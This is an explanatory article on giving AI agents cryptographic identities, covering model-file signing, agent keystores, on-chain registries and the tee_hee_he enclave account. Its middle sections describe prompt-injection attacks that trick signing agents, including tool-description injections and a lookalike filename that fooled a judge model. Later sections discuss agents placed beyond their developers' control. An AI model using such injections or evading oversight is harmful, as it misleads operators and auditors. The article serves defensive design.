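# Cryptographic identity for AI systems whose weights can be copied or modified

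## What a signature proves, and why a model is an unusual signer

Cryptographic identity for an AI system lets outsiders check mathematically that a message came from that system. Its main tool is the digital signature, which banks, browsers and software publishers already use to identify people, companies and machines. AI models are awkward signers because a model is physically a file, which the organisation that trained it can copy, edit and run on any input.

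Identifying AI systems became a practical problem once companies let AI agents send email, make purchases and write code. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that people who know they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one, and that an investigator may not know whom to question after an incident. A request to a website can include a line of text naming the system that sent it, but any other program can send the same line. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake if the signer can keep its key secret.

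### Keys, signatures and hashes

A signer starts by running a program that produces two matching numbers, together called a key pair. The signing key stays secret. The public key goes out to the world. (Standards documents usually call the signing key the "private key".) Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, break a signature scheme into three algorithms:

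- Key generation takes a security parameter *k*, which sets how hard the scheme is to break, and outputs a public key *P* and a signing key *S*. It must use randomness, or an attacker could run it and get the same *S*.
- Signing takes a message *M* and the key *S*, and outputs a signature *σ*.
- Verification takes *σ*, *M* and *P*, and outputs true or false.

Anyone can carry out the last step, since nothing in it is secret. If someone alters a character of *M* after signing, verification fails.

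Because messages vary in length, most schemes sign a short digest of the message, which a hash function produces. A hash function turns any file, from a one-line email to the weights of a large model, into a string of fixed length. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that gives an output fixed in advance, or to find two different inputs that give the same output. Without the second property, a signature on a harmless message could also be valid for a harmful one. A developer can also use a hash to commit to a model by publishing the hash of the weights while keeping the weights themselves private. The developer then can't pass off different weights as the originals.

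The most important security property is unforgeability, which Goldwasser and colleagues defined against an attacker who knows *P* and can ask the real signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. They had in mind signers such as a notary, who has to sign more or less any document that a customer brings in. The attacker succeeds by then producing a valid signature on even one message that the signer never signed, gibberish included. The attack counts as a break if it finishes in time polynomial in *k* and succeeds with a probability of at least one over some polynomial in *k*.

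They proved that forging signatures in their scheme is as hard as factoring large numbers. Unforgeability always depends on the assumption that some problem of this kind is hard. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer.

The definition of forgery excludes cases where an attacker gets the real signer to sign the target message, and this exclusion matters a great deal for AI. The mathematics protects against signatures made without the key, but not against someone who can get the keyholder to sign.

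### What a signature leaves out

A valid signature is strong evidence that someone applied the signing key to this exact message, but it doesn't show who did. According to NIST's standard, anyone with a consistent key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted organisation signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner. That ties the key to a name, but it still doesn't show who used the key. The standard also covers the case where one party generates a key pair for another. The generating party knows the signing key, so everyone else has to trust it "not to masquerade as the owner". This is a minor concern for human employees but the standard situation for AI models, because a model's developer or operator normally sets up everything around it.

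A signature also does not prove that the signer understood what they signed. The signing algorithm takes in a string of bits, so it can produce a valid signature on a contract that the signer never opened.

A program can be a signer, since NIST's glossary allows a "party" to be a person, an organisation, a device or a process. But the standard also requires the party to guard its key, which is difficult for a model.

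### What there is to a model

A language model consists of weights, the numbers set during training, and a program that combines them with input text. The program computes how likely each next word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text the model is processing at a given moment is its context. Chan and colleagues use "system" for the weights plus the software that runs them, and "instance" for one context with one user, roughly a single chat session.

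The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the context, stores memories between sessions and carries out the actions requested in the model's output. When an agent "signs" something, the model usually only outputs a text request, and the harness or another program computes the signature.

Copying is easy at every level. An operator can load the same weights on two machines, or save a running instance partway through its work and start two copies from that point. Chatbot users create branches without noticing. Chan and colleagues point out that asking for a new answer to an earlier question creates a second branch, which shares the first one's history but need not have any connection with it afterwards. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, changes the weights and so creates a successor. An unrelated model that takes over the old one's job can also be a successor.

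*AgenTEE* (2026), a design for running agents confidentially on devices outside data centres, identifies two things to protect in the software that runs a model: the weights, which encode what the model has learned, and the temporary working state, which encodes the context it has processed. The harness may store more. A secret kept in any of these places is data on someone's machine, and without special protection whoever controls the machine can read it.

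### A readable key is a shared key

The basic argument takes five steps.

1. A model's output depends on its weights, its context, the code that runs them, and the random numbers the code uses to choose among likely words.
2. Whoever holds all of these can run the computation again and get the same output.
3. If a signing key sits in readable form in the weights or the context, whoever can read them can also copy the key out and sign any message, without running the model at all.
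4. Verification uses only the signature, the message and the public key, so it gives the same answer whoever did the signing.
5. The key therefore belongs, in practice, to everyone who can read the place where it is stored.

A key stored in a closed model's weights is available to the developer and any operator with access to those weights. If the weights are public, the key is available to anyone with an internet connection. A key in the context is exposed to a different group, including whoever runs the harness and whoever keeps its logs.

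Step 3 needs no replay, so the secret remains unprotected even though real computers don't repeat the calculations in step 2 perfectly. Chan and colleagues note that two instances sharing a chip could interfere with each other slightly through approximate arithmetic.

Training could spread a signing key across billions of weights, so that the model can use the key but nobody has yet found it. This is a weak basis for an identity unless there is a proof that analysis can't recover the key. Whoever holds the weights can't simply read the key, but can still run the model, inspect every intermediate number and try different inputs until the model produces a signature. If the model refuses to sign, a developer can try to train the refusal away.

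The argument applies to models more than to people because it is routine to read a password out of a model or restart the model from an earlier state and ask again. Nobody can do either to a person in practice, although human memory is also physical and perhaps copyable in principle.

There are three possible solutions, each with a drawback. The simplest is to keep the key away from the model. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) treats the model's process as untrusted and has a separate program hold the keys in secure hardware. The model can request an action but cannot access any key. This is a sensible protection against theft, but the signature then identifies whoever controls the separate program, and the model at most requested the action.

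*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) considers the same arrangement from the attacker's side. Configuration files expose keys directly, and software vaults still place the raw key in readable memory when a program requests it. Moving the key into hardware prevents the attacker from reading it, so the attacker must instead convince the agent to use it. An attacker who does this has not committed forgery under the 1988 definition.

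Another way is to put the model and its key in protected hardware, in an enclave meant to keep out even the machine's owner. Anyone relying on the signature then has to trust the chip's maker. The third is program obfuscation, which would hide the key inside a program that anyone could run without being able to extract the key. Even if the obfuscation were perfect, whoever held the program could run it on any inputs they chose, as many times as they liked.

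### One promise, four tests

Suppose a developer trains a model, A, and publishes a public key for it. A's harness loads the matching signing key from a file into the context. A writes "I will report faults in my successor", and the message goes out with a valid signature. An outside auditor files it. A year later the developer fine-tunes A into a new model, B, and replaces A with B. What does the signed message prove now?

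The developer can read the key, so it can forge A's signature on the statement "I have examined my successor and found no faults," and the auditor's software will accept it. The developer could also have written the original promise. Proofs of security don't rule this out. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity framework for autonomous agents and proves that impersonating a registered agent is infeasible, but the theorem covers only adversaries who do not possess the agent's private key, which excludes a developer that made the key or can read it.

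This failure suggests a test of *exclusive control*, meaning that only the intended party can cause a signature. "Cause" is broader than "hold the key" because an operator could lock itself out of the key and still feed A doctored records in which B looks flawless. A would read them honestly and sign the all-clear that the operator wanted. We still treat a deceived person's signature as their own, but an operator has more power over A than a deceiver has over a person. It can restart A from the same saved state a thousand times, vary the wording and keep the one signature it likes.

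Now suppose that the developer leaves the key unchanged but quietly connects a cheaper model, C, to the harness. C writes the reports, the harness signs them, and they all verify as A's. *Model binding* requires a signature to show which weights produced the message. Ordinary keys fail this requirement because key generation does not depend on any model. Ramil and colleagues write that an unbound key "cannot prove which model that entity runs".

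Their framework publishes a hash of the weights next to the key, but outsiders who can't see the weights can't check that the hash matches what is running. The framework therefore monitors behaviour, such as response times and refusal rates. By their own analysis, a swap of the weights escapes detection if every monitored measure stays within its tolerance. Stronger candidates are attestation, in which a chip signs a report of what it has loaded, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation ran correctly without revealing the weights.

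Copies of a model can sign conflicting statements even when everyone involved is honest. The operator starts two instances of A from one saved state, each with the key in its context. One receives B's full test logs and signs "B hides its errors". The other receives a summary and signs "I found no faults in B". Both signatures are valid and both come from A's weights, so model binding can't show which statement to rely on. Ramil and colleagues call a model hash only a "partial" identifier, since every agent that starts from the same release shares it. A date in the message doesn't settle which statement came first, because the keyholder can sign any date. An auditor who receives only the "no faults" message has no reason to suspect that the other exists.

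*Single history* requires that two copies cannot both act as the party and sign conflicting statements unnoticed. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each branch its own identifier with a link to its ancestor, which would at least expose the split. They concede that a user could avoid the link by pasting an old instance's inputs into a new one by hand.

If B inherits the harness and the key, it can sign the statement "That promise was A's, and I am not bound by it" with the same key that signed the promise. The auditor's software would treat this as A retracting its promise. If the developer retires the key instead, the old promise still verifies, but no running system can sign a report with that key. Fine-tuning also complicates the promise itself, because A undertook to report the faults of its successor, B. If B is also A's continuation, it now has to report on itself.

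The *continuity* test requires that it be settled whether the identity passes to a modified or replacement model, and who decides. Chan and colleagues recommend that a fine-tuned system receive a new system identifier linked to the old one. From the link, the auditor could learn that B descends from A, but not whether B owes anybody a report. If nobody has settled that in advance, the developer can choose an answer after the faults appear.

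## Keys held by developers and operators: signed model files and agent credentials

In the simplest arrangements, a person or an organisation holds the signing key rather than the model. Developers sign a model's files before publishing them. Operators let an agent use a key to sign code, documents or payments on their behalf. Companies have deployed both methods, which work fairly well for their intended purposes.

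### A signature over a folder of files

A published model is a folder that contains the weights, usually split across several large files, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments the model processes. Anyone who downloads the folder from a public hub has reason to check whether the developer released it and whether the hub or an intruder has changed it since.

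The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for answering this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a "detached" signature, a small separate file that covers the whole folder and leaves the model itself as it was. Signers may use a long-lived key of their own. The project's developers recommend Sigstore, a public service that issues a fresh certificate for each signing. The steps are:

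1. The signing software hashes every file and writes the paths and hashes into a list, the manifest.
2. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account. An automated training pipeline can present an identity of its own instead.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a public key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate stays valid only long enough to sign one model.
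4. The software signs the manifest with the matching signing key.
5. The signature and the certificate go into a public log, and the signer gets back a proof that the entry exists.

To verify a model, a user specifies the identity they expect the signer to have, such as an email address at the developer's company. The software checks that the certificate carries that identity, that the log contains the entry and that the signature fits the manifest. Then it hashes the files on the user's disk and compares each result with the manifest. The log entry lets the check work even after the certificate expires, so the developer doesn't have to guard one key for years.

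The log also exposes misuse. An insider who obtained a certificate in the company's name could release a rogue model, but the log entry would be public. This helps only if someone at the company watches the log. Anyone who takes over the account or the training pipeline can still get a valid signature before anyone notices.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, explains the reasons for this design. Separate hashes let computers work through a very large model in parallel, and a user who needs only one of several file formats can check only that one. A single signature over the full list also prevents people from combining files from different releases. The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

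### One changed weight

Changing a single weight changes the hash of the file that contains it, so verification fails. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on a small IBM model. Verification succeeds on the signed folder, but after the user deletes one configuration file, the same command fails with the error "Signature mismatch".

The signature check doesn't measure how much a model has changed. Adding a hidden backdoor makes the check fail, but so does a harmless conversion. A common example is quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The quantised model may answer most questions as before, but its weight files no longer match the signed ones. CoSAI therefore asks for a new signature after quantisation, retraining, fine-tuning or distillation (training one model to imitate another's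 outputs). If an outsider quantises the model, the new signature is the outsider's and carries no assurance from the original developer.

A new signature does not by itself connect the new model to the old one. To connect them, CoSAI proposes signed provenance claims of the form "model X has been generated by following process P with inputs I". A firm that fine-tunes a public model, for example, would sign a statement containing the new model's hash, the base model's hash and a description of the training data. A user can then check the firm's signature, match the new hash to the downloaded files, and match the base hash to the manifest that the original developer signed. If every later firm does the same, users can trace each model back to the original through signed statements. The OpenSSF software did not yet support such claims when CoSAI published its paper in September 2025, though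 its developers planned to add them.

The family tree proves that each firm made its claim, but not that the training happened. A firm could have started from some other model. CoSAI accepts this and relies on reputation, so users choose which signers to believe and stop believing any who turn out to have lied. Anyone can claim descent from a public model without its developer's consent. A firm can also hide its model's descent by deleting the detached signature file and signing the weights as its own work. CoSAI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, but while signing stops a stranger from passing off a model as NVIDIA's, it does little to stop a stranger from claiming NVIDIA's model as their own.

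These signatures are made on a model's weights, not by the model, which never needs to run. For someone who holds the files, model binding is about as strong as it can be. A customer who uses the model over the internet receives only text, and linking that text to the signed weights takes attestation or a proof. The developer has exclusive control for as long as its accounts are secure. Single history doesn't apply, because every copy of the files verifies equally well and none has produced any output. The format does best on continuity, because a modified model always needs a new signature and whoever modified it can declare its link to the original.

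### IDs for running instances

Two instances with identical weights can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. Chan and colleagues therefore want each instance to have its own identity. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that plane's maintenance history.

An ID in their proposal has a unique string and a set of attributes. The attributes can be anything a counterparty might want to know, such as the deployer's name, the results of safety tests, past incidents, or whether the instance's instructions include a jailbreak (text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training). Links between IDs would help an investigator trace an influence campaign in which one instance starts a separate instance for each person it targets.

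An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, or invent one and attribute it to a reputable deployer. A deployer's signature on the ID protects against both, but not against what Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing, in which an attacker attaches somebody else's genuine ID to their own instance. A signed ID is only data, so it can be copied as easily as the instance. The standard cryptographic remedy is to put a public key in the ID and make the instance prove, each time it presents the ID, that it can use the matching signing key. Someone other than the model then has to keep that key.

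Even a verifiable ID is only as reliable as whoever wrote it, a problem that Chan and colleagues leave aside. They recommend limited trials of IDs, mainly where the stakes are high. For example, a payment service might slow down requests from instances without an ID, but they think it should still give those instances access.

### A signing request from start to finish

An attacker may be able to get a signature through a model even if the model can't read the signing key. The model receives its operator's instructions and the contents of an email as one stream of text, so it may follow a line in the email such as "first sign the attached contract". This attack is called prompt injection. The model then sends a properly formed request over a valid session, and the device that holds the key signs. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets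 the program to use that authority for them.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* describes a series of checks between the agent and the key. An operator might, for instance, review a software patch and then want an agent to apply it and sign the commit (the record of the change in the project's history).

1. Before the agent reads anything, the operator hashes the approved content and registers the hash with a control program. The agent has no access to the command that does this.
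2. The agent opens a session and receives a token. The token fixes the operator's exact request, the permitted tools, an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures (15 signatures and 300 seconds in the tests).
3. The agent applies the patch and asks for a signature.
4. The control program checks the token, hashes what the agent has submitted and compares the result with the registered hash. If they differ, it rejects the request in under a millisecond.
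5. A second language model, acting as a judge, compares the operator's request with details such as the tool, the file name and the file size. It never sees the document itself.
6. The hardware signs and hands back only the signature.

The request waits for human approval before the last step if the operator can't register a hash, perhaps because the agent will write the patch itself, or if the agent has fetched outside content during the session. If nobody responds, the request is treated as refused.

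The researchers attacked this system with AgentDojo, a public test suite of injected instructions, using three models that tend to follow them. The attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials without the protections and in none with them. A quarter of the trials were attempts to read a key file, which can't succeed once there is no such file. The other 108 are more informative because even the unprotected runs kept the key in a keystore (in these tests, mostly a software emulation of one), and the attackers still got 18 bad signatures in those runs.

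A second set of attacks hid the instructions in the descriptions of the agent's tools, as a malicious tool supplier might. The table pools the results for two of the models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Protection in place | Name of the attacker's file | Bad signatures without it | Bad signatures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered hash | Unrelated to the right file | 17 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
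| Human approval | Unrelated to the right file | 56 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Judge alone | Unrelated to the right file | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Judge alone | Plausible variant of the right name | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

The zero for the registered hash is nearly guaranteed by the definition of a hash, since a different file doesn't match. The zero for human approval is more doubtful. The judge approved every malicious request in that experiment, and the requests failed because they timed out. In the harmless control tasks, software approved the request automatically. Since no person made any of these decisions, the experiment didn't test whether someone facing their fortieth approval of the day would notice the bad one. The researchers list approval fatigue as a limitation.

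The judge did well until the attacker used a more plausible file name. When the operator had asked for a signature on "contract.txt" and the attacker substituted "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge missed the substitution in all 60 trials. The judge also takes about a second per request. The researchers conclude that security must not depend on the judge, and that it is useful for sparing a human some of the more obvious alarms.

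An operator who knows in advance exactly what the agent should sign can get strong protection. But operators mostly want agents for work whose result they don't yet know, and in those cases the protection depends on a person reading the request.

### Wallets and registries

Payments are easier to protect because their amounts can be capped. Coinbase, the US cryptocurrency exchange, sells wallets for AI agents. Its *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes caps on each transaction and session, transaction screening, and keys kept in Coinbase's infrastructure, where neither the prompt nor the model can reach them. With caps of $20 per payment and $100 per session, injected text could cost the operator at most $100 per session.

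A signed statement has no such size. If injected text gets model A to sign "I found no faults in B", that one signature is enough to do all the damage, so a quota of 15 would not prevent it.

According to the documentation for Base, a blockchain on which these wallets operate, the agent logs in with a one-time code sent by email. Anyone who can read that mailbox may be able to use the wallet. Coinbase markets the product as "self-custody", but the keys are stored on its servers, and outsiders have to trust its account of who can use them.

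A stranger also can't tell from a wallet address whose agent is paying. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard that adds a public registry of agents to Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers) that also runs programs. It was proposed in August 2025 and went live in January 2026. Each agent gets a number in the form of a token, which its owner can transfer like any other digital asset. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the network addresses where others can reach it. Clients can post ratings of the agent in a second registry, and the design also includes a third for independent checks of an agent's work.

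The register grew quickly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May 2026, but only 3% of those on Ethereum had a valid registration file and at least one working service. The highest share on any of the three chains was 15%. The top 1% of owner wallets on Ethereum held 58.5% of its registered agents.

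The ratings were worse, with between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, behaving like coordinated fake accounts. Building up or wrecking an agent's reputation cost a median of about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. The signatures are all valid, but they prove only that certain wallets posted certain ratings, and creating a wallet is free.

### The same key with a different model

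An operator can swap the model behind any of these keys, as the developer did with model C, and the keystore experiments show how much an agent's behavior could change without anyone outside noticing. The researchers ran the same system with four models in turn. In the unprotected runs, Qwen2.5-72B obeyed the injected instructions in 11 of 48 trials, and MiniMax-M27 in 1 of 48. Someone relying on the agent's signature could not tell which of the two was running, because the agent's registration card lists a public key, the permitted tools and a date, and a signature from either model's session verifies in the same way.

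The operator may not know about a change. In the researchers' tests, gpt-oss-120b had an attack success rate of 14.6% through one hosting service and 21.7% through another, under the same model name and with nominally the same weights.

ERC-8004 has the same gap, since none of the registration file fields in the draft text published by Ethereum identifies the model. The draft also lets the owner update the file, and it states that the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should bind together the operator, the model or software version, the wallet's authority and the permitted tasks. That would be an improvement, but a version number entered by the operator would still be an unverified claim.

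The third registry could hold better evidence, such as an attestation or a proof of which model produced an output, but it isn't in service. Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment on the three chains, and Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, reports that as of September its designers had withdrawn it for rework. Singh also warns that a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so earlier ratings may no longer describe it.

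An agent's ownership can also change. In the first draft of ERC-8004, every change to an entry had to come from the agent's own registered address. The later design lets whoever owns the agent's token make changes. A sale clears the payment wallet from the record, but the agent's number and ratings pass to the buyer, who can immediately use them for a different model.

### Somebody to hold responsible

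The best defence of these designs is that they are meant to identify the person or firm responsible for what a model does, not the model itself. A merchant who sells to an agent wants to know who will pay and whom to sue, and has little use for a hash of the weights. A firm that signs through an agent can't easily blame the model afterwards, since the firm chose the model, wrote its instructions and set its spending limits. Replacing the model doesn't release the firm from its obligations, because they always belonged to the firm.

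On this view continuity is hardly a puzzle, because companies change their staff and software all the time and their contracts survive. Exclusive control also looks better if the intended party is the operator. The keystore with a registered hash comes close to meeting that test, and a wallet with spending caps at least limits what a failure costs. If the intended party is the model, the design fails at once, because the operator can register any hash it likes and obtain a signature on it. (Some designs try to lock the operator out by generating the key inside an enclave.)

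Single history holds for payments but little else. If two copies of an agent try to spend the same money, the blockchain orders the transactions and accepts only one. But if the copies sign conflicting statements, no ledger would detect the conflict. The keystore records each signature, but in the prototype this record is an ordinary log file with no protection against tampering, so the operator could delete an entry that revealed the conflict.

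The defence works only if the key can be traced to a person or organisation, and often it can't be. A company's signing certificate usually identifies the company, but an ERC-8004 entry identifies only a wallet, whose owner may be anonymous and may have bought the entry recently.

These arrangements also don't provide the assurance needed when the operator is the party in doubt. The auditor who received A's report on its successor wanted to know what A had found, but has only the developer's word for it. The auditor has some reason to trust that word, because a developer who signs a false report risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

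## An agent given sole control of its account: the tee_hee_he experiment

In October 2024 a group of developers tried to give an AI agent sole control of an X (formerly Twitter) account, @tee_hee_he, and an Ethereum wallet. The developers came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots. A program generated the account's password and the wallet's signing key inside an enclave, where the developers couldn't read them. The team wanted outsiders to be able to check who could use these credentials, whereas users of Coinbase's wallets have to trust what the company tells them about who can use the keys.

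### The hidden human

An AI account called Truth Terminal had become famous on X earlier that year. According to Nous Research, it depended on a person to copy the model's text and post it by hand. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, describe the same account as an autonomous chatbot that managed itself. Followers couldn't tell from the posts which description was right, because a post looks the same whether a person or the AI submits it.

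The tee_hee_he team called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. To solve it, the team had to show that no human knew the account's current password. A promise to leave the account alone or forget the password wouldn't be enough, since anyone who had seen the password might have written it down. The developers could also rewrite the agent's software without its followers noticing, so the team had to show that the program controlling the account was the one they had published.

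### Changing the locks

Enclaves, which shut out even a machine's owner, are already common. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), phones use them to protect fingerprint checks and keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". The tee_hee_he team used Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). Their virtual machine had no remote login, so an administrator could stop it but had no ordinary way to look inside.

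The Ethereum key was the easy part. Ethereum lets whoever holds a wallet's key spend from it, so the program only had to generate the key inside the enclave and never send it out. The X account was harder because people had opened it and had several ways back in. Nous Research describes this handover:

1. The developers give the program an email address and its password. They chose Cock.li, an email provider that allows a mailbox with no recovery address. The program confirms that no recovery option exists, generates a new password inside the enclave and changes the mailbox to it.
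2. The program opens a web browser inside the enclave, logs in to X with the password the developers know, and replaces that password too.
3. It links the X account to the mailbox from step 1, so any "reset password" message goes where only the program can read it.
4. It deletes any linked phone number, disconnects other apps and ends all existing sessions.
5. It obtains an access token, which lets it read, post and send direct messages without using the browser.

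Each step removes a specific way to regain access to the account. For example, a developer's phone could have stayed logged in after the password change, and an app authorised months earlier could have kept its permission to post.

However, nobody could lock out the companies that hosted the accounts. X's staff still ran its account system, and Cock.li's administrators could presumably have reset the mailbox. Nous Research suggests that platforms could one day run their login systems in enclaves that outsiders can check, which would make it much simpler to hand an account to an agent.

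### Remote attestation, step by step

From outside, an account run from an enclave looks exactly like one run from a laptop. Remote attestation lets an outsider tell them apart. The hardware produces a signed report, called a quote, about the program it is running. Nous Research lists its four most important parts:

- The *measurement* is a hash of the whole virtual machine image and the settings it started with.
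- The *user report data* is a field that the program inside the enclave fills in itself, often with a public key it has just generated.
- The *hardware status* shows whether the machine's low-level software is a version known to be secure.
- The *signature chain* links the signature on the quote to Intel's public key through a series of certificates.

Someone checking a quote starts with the signatures. If the chain leads back to Intel, a genuine chip made the quote, assuming that nobody has extracted the chip's attestation key. The checker then looks at the hardware status, hashes the published software and compares the result with the measurement. A match identifies the program, but somebody has to read the source code to learn what it does.

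The real check had more parts. Phala, the company that supplied the underlying software, explains that a TDX quote also contains four registers recording how the machine started and what it loaded. The last register works as a log to which software can add entries but from which it can't remove them. It starts at zero, and each new entry *e* changes its value *R* by the rule

*R*(new) = SHA-384(*R*(old) followed by *e*)

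where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Altering, dropping or reordering an entry would change the final value. A checker who has the list of entries can therefore repeat the calculation and compare the result with the quote. For tee_hee_he the list had three entries: a hash of the file system, a hash of the settings file that named the agent's program, and a hash of a certificate. Phala repeated the calculation and got the value in the quote.

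The settings file also contained secrets, such as API keys (passwords for outside services), so the team couldn't publish it and nobody else could hash it. Phala worked around this with a zero-knowledge proof that a file with the correct hash had the expected program name in the expected place.

The code Phala published for the proof checks only the one line and the overall hash. The other lines stay hidden, and a sceptic can't rule out that they gave the program unusual settings or started a second program beside it. Phala also concedes that the base system was not yet fully reproducible, so an outsider who rebuilt it from source might not get an identical copy. Two of the three registers that Phala says cover the system's start-up are all zeros in the quote it prints, and Phala doesn't explain why in its post. None of this is evidence of cheating, but an outsider in 2024 had to take more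 on trust than the team's slogans suggested.

### Why the quote contained the account's name

The team published the agent's code, so anyone with a suitable Intel machine could run the same program and get a genuine quote for it. Because every copy of the program has the same measurement, the user report data had to show which copy controlled the account.

The tee_hee_he program reset the password of its X account, then immediately requested a quote with the account's name in that field. Intel's signature shows that the quote came from a real enclave, and the measurement shows that the published program was running there and so filled in the field. That program writes the account name only after changing the password, so it must have changed the password, and thereby taken control of the account, before the chip signed the quote. A developer could have removed the reset step to keep the old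 password, but the altered program would have had a different measurement.

The same method works for signing keys. A program generates a key pair inside an enclave and puts the public key in the field. Anyone who has checked the quote can then use that key to check the program's signatures.

An account name ties posts to the agent less securely than a public key would, because posts on X carry no signature. The quote showed only who could log in when the chip signed it. If X's staff had given the account back to the developers a day later, the same quote would still have passed every check. Nous Research mentions a remedy in which the agent signs each post with its Ethereum key and readers disregard unsigned posts. Readers could then have relied on the key, whoever controlled the login.

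### Who wrote the posts?

The enclave contained the account credentials, the agent's memory and the loop that made it post every half hour, but not the language model. For each post, the program sent text to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, and used the response. Nous Research says it trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully.

This leaves a large gap in the proof of autonomy. Someone at OpenRouter, or at the company hosting the model, could have swapped the model for another or typed the replies by hand. The enclave would have posted them, and the quote would have looked no different. The team had removed hidden human control of the X account, but couldn't show that no human was writing the model's replies.

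The experiment therefore fails the model binding test, because its key and account belonged to the harness and not to any particular weights. To bind them to a model, the team would also have had to run the model in an attested enclave, which requires GPUs with the same kind of protection.

The experiment does much better on exclusive control, at least against its own developers. If the chip was sound and the hidden settings were harmless, they couldn't log in as the agent or copy its key. They could still switch the agent off, and Nous Research admits that "we can simply pull the power plug". They could probably also have cancelled the API key used to pay for the model. Hu and colleagues point out that a banned account or a retired model immediately stops any agent that uses a hosted model. But exclusive control concerns only whether others can speak for the agent, not whether they can silence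 it. OpenRouter is a more serious problem because it could choose the agent's words.

The power switch matters for the claim that the agent was "fully autonomous". Hu and colleagues call an agent autonomous if it acts without continuous supervision, even if someone could still take control, and sovereign only if no higher power can override it. By these definitions, tee_hee_he was autonomous at most, because someone could switch it off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly argues that having a wallet doesn't make an agent independent of human control while somebody else can shut down its servers.

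The design does best on the single history test. A second copy of the program would have generated its own passwords and Ethereum key, so it couldn't have posted as @tee_hee_he or spent from the same wallet. Two copies could have acted as one party only if someone had cloned the enclave with its secrets inside.

### Seven days of ownership

The developers also built in a way to regain access to the account. Seven days after launch, the program would print the credentials to a log they could read. They could then take the account back or pass it to what Nous Research calls "a new AI owner".

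The team had decided in advance that the developers would choose the agent's successor, and had made that rule public. Few agent projects plan for continuity in this way. The rule also limited how long the quote was good evidence of the agent's sole control, but the quote didn't show that limit. Someone who checked it in the second week without knowing about the timer would have wrongly concluded that the developers were still locked out.

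The announcement doesn't mention whether the timer also released the Ethereum key. If it didn't, the identity would have split on the seventh day, with the X account going to the developers' chosen successor while the wallet stayed with the old enclave.

An exit like this is necessary if a key is otherwise confined to its enclave. If the developers fix a bug, the corrected program has a new measurement and can't get the old key unless the old program contains a rule for handing it over. Without such a rule, the identity ends at the first update, but the rule also allows whoever it favours to eventually take over.

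There is also a safety argument for the timer. Hu and colleagues warn that locking an unreliable model into an enclave can worsen the damage if the model makes bad decisions or an attacker manipulates it, especially without a kill switch. Stronger proof that nobody can interfere with an agent also means that people can do less about a harmful post.

### An uncertain ending

Phala's timeline has the agent starting at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October 2024. Within ninety minutes a stranger had launched a cryptocurrency token called $TEE, which soon had a nominal value of $45 million. Phala claimed that the attestation made it easy to verify that neither the agent nor its developers had any link with the token. That is only half right. The attestation could help show what the agent's program did, but the developers could have launched a token from any computer they liked, and no quote from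 the enclave would have recorded it. (There is no good evidence that they did.)

*Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, by "Dead Chain(aka Ethereum) Anonymous User", claims that someone then reported the account and that X suspended it, blocking access for six days. The writer concludes that humans had "killed" the supposedly independent agent in one day. No reliable source confirms this story, and the writer had a reason to tell it, since the post promotes a rival agent with its own token. The post includes an attestation for the rival dated 4 November, one day before tee_hee_he's timer was due to run out, so the writer may not have known what happened afterwards.

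The suspension is at least plausible, and it would have exploited the design's weakest point, its dependence on X. The enclave could keep the password secret, but it couldn't make X accept it. An appeal would have needed a human, and no human had access until the seventh day. The anonymous writer proposed a sound way to avoid this. The rival agent would publish every message as an Ethereum transaction under its own signature, and its X account would only repeat them. If X suspended the account, the agent could still publish.

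### Agents with offspring

Two months later, Phala helped launch Spore.fun, a more ambitious experiment in which agents had to earn their own running costs. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed these agents. Each one generated its X credentials inside an enclave, launched a token and used the proceeds to rent computing power. Hu and Rong report that the language models also ran in Phala's enclaves, which removed the dependence on an outside model service. However, outsiders could identify the model only if the attestation covered its weights.

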